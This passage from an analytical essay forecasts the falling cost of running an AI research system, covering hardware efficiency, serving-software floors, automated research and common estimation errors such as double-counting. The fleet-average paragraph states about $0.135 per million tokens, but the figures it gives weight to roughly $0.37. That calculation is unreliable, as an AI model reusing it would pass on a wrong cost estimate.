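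The chip figure measures operations per joule. Davidson and colleagues expect a 200-fold gain from current technology and about three-million-fold at the physical limit for ordinary computing. But electricity is a small part of the cost of a token, and Ma and Patterson warn that faster arithmetic doesn't necessarily speed up decode. A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would therefore cut the cost of a token far less than 200-fold, unless purchase prices fell and memory improved too. The production figure assumes that AI chips could use 100 times their present share of the world's electricity, and that solar power could raise the total supply 3,000-fold. That would allow far more copies of the system to run but wouldn't make each one cheaper.

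Automated research could still bring the dates forward. If copies of the system gave its developer ten times as much research labour, progress would be 2.4 times as fast under the more pessimistic formula for substituting labour for compute. A year's software and training progress could then take five months, after which the untuned system would cost about $150 an hour and the tuned one about $375. The extra labour can't push serving software past the floor, so nearly all of the tuned system's gain would have to come from training.

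### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

Counting a saving twice is the easiest error to make. If the training row used Gundlach and colleagues' full 3.2-fold rate, the serving gains would appear in two rows, and the untuned system's one-year cost would come out at $69 instead of $100. A forecaster would make the same error by adding a row for speculative decoding to a serving gain from MLPerf's interactive test, because Nvidia already used multi-token prediction in that test.

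An estimate below the hardware floor must be wrong. The untuned system's floor is $200 an hour in its present format, so better serving software can cut the cost by at most a factor of five. The high case, a 4.4-fold cut, leaves the cost 14% above the floor. Assuming that the next MLPerf round will match the last and adding another 1.6-fold gain would give $142 an hour, which is impossible without changing the model or the chip. The forecaster has to recalculate the floor after any such change.

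Applying the newest chip's cost to a whole fleet understates the average. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. If all seven million served DeepSeek R1, with the Hoppers at SemiAnalysis's cost for an H100 ($0.59 per million tokens) and the Blackwells at its cost for a GB200 ($0.082), the average would be about $0.135, or 65% more than the GB200 figure.

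A forecast of falling costs can also be right even if prices rise. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing, especially for agents with long contexts, to raise prices for the most capable models even as serving gets more efficient. So if the researcher system still sells for $1,000 an hour in late 2027, the cost of running it may have fallen anyway.
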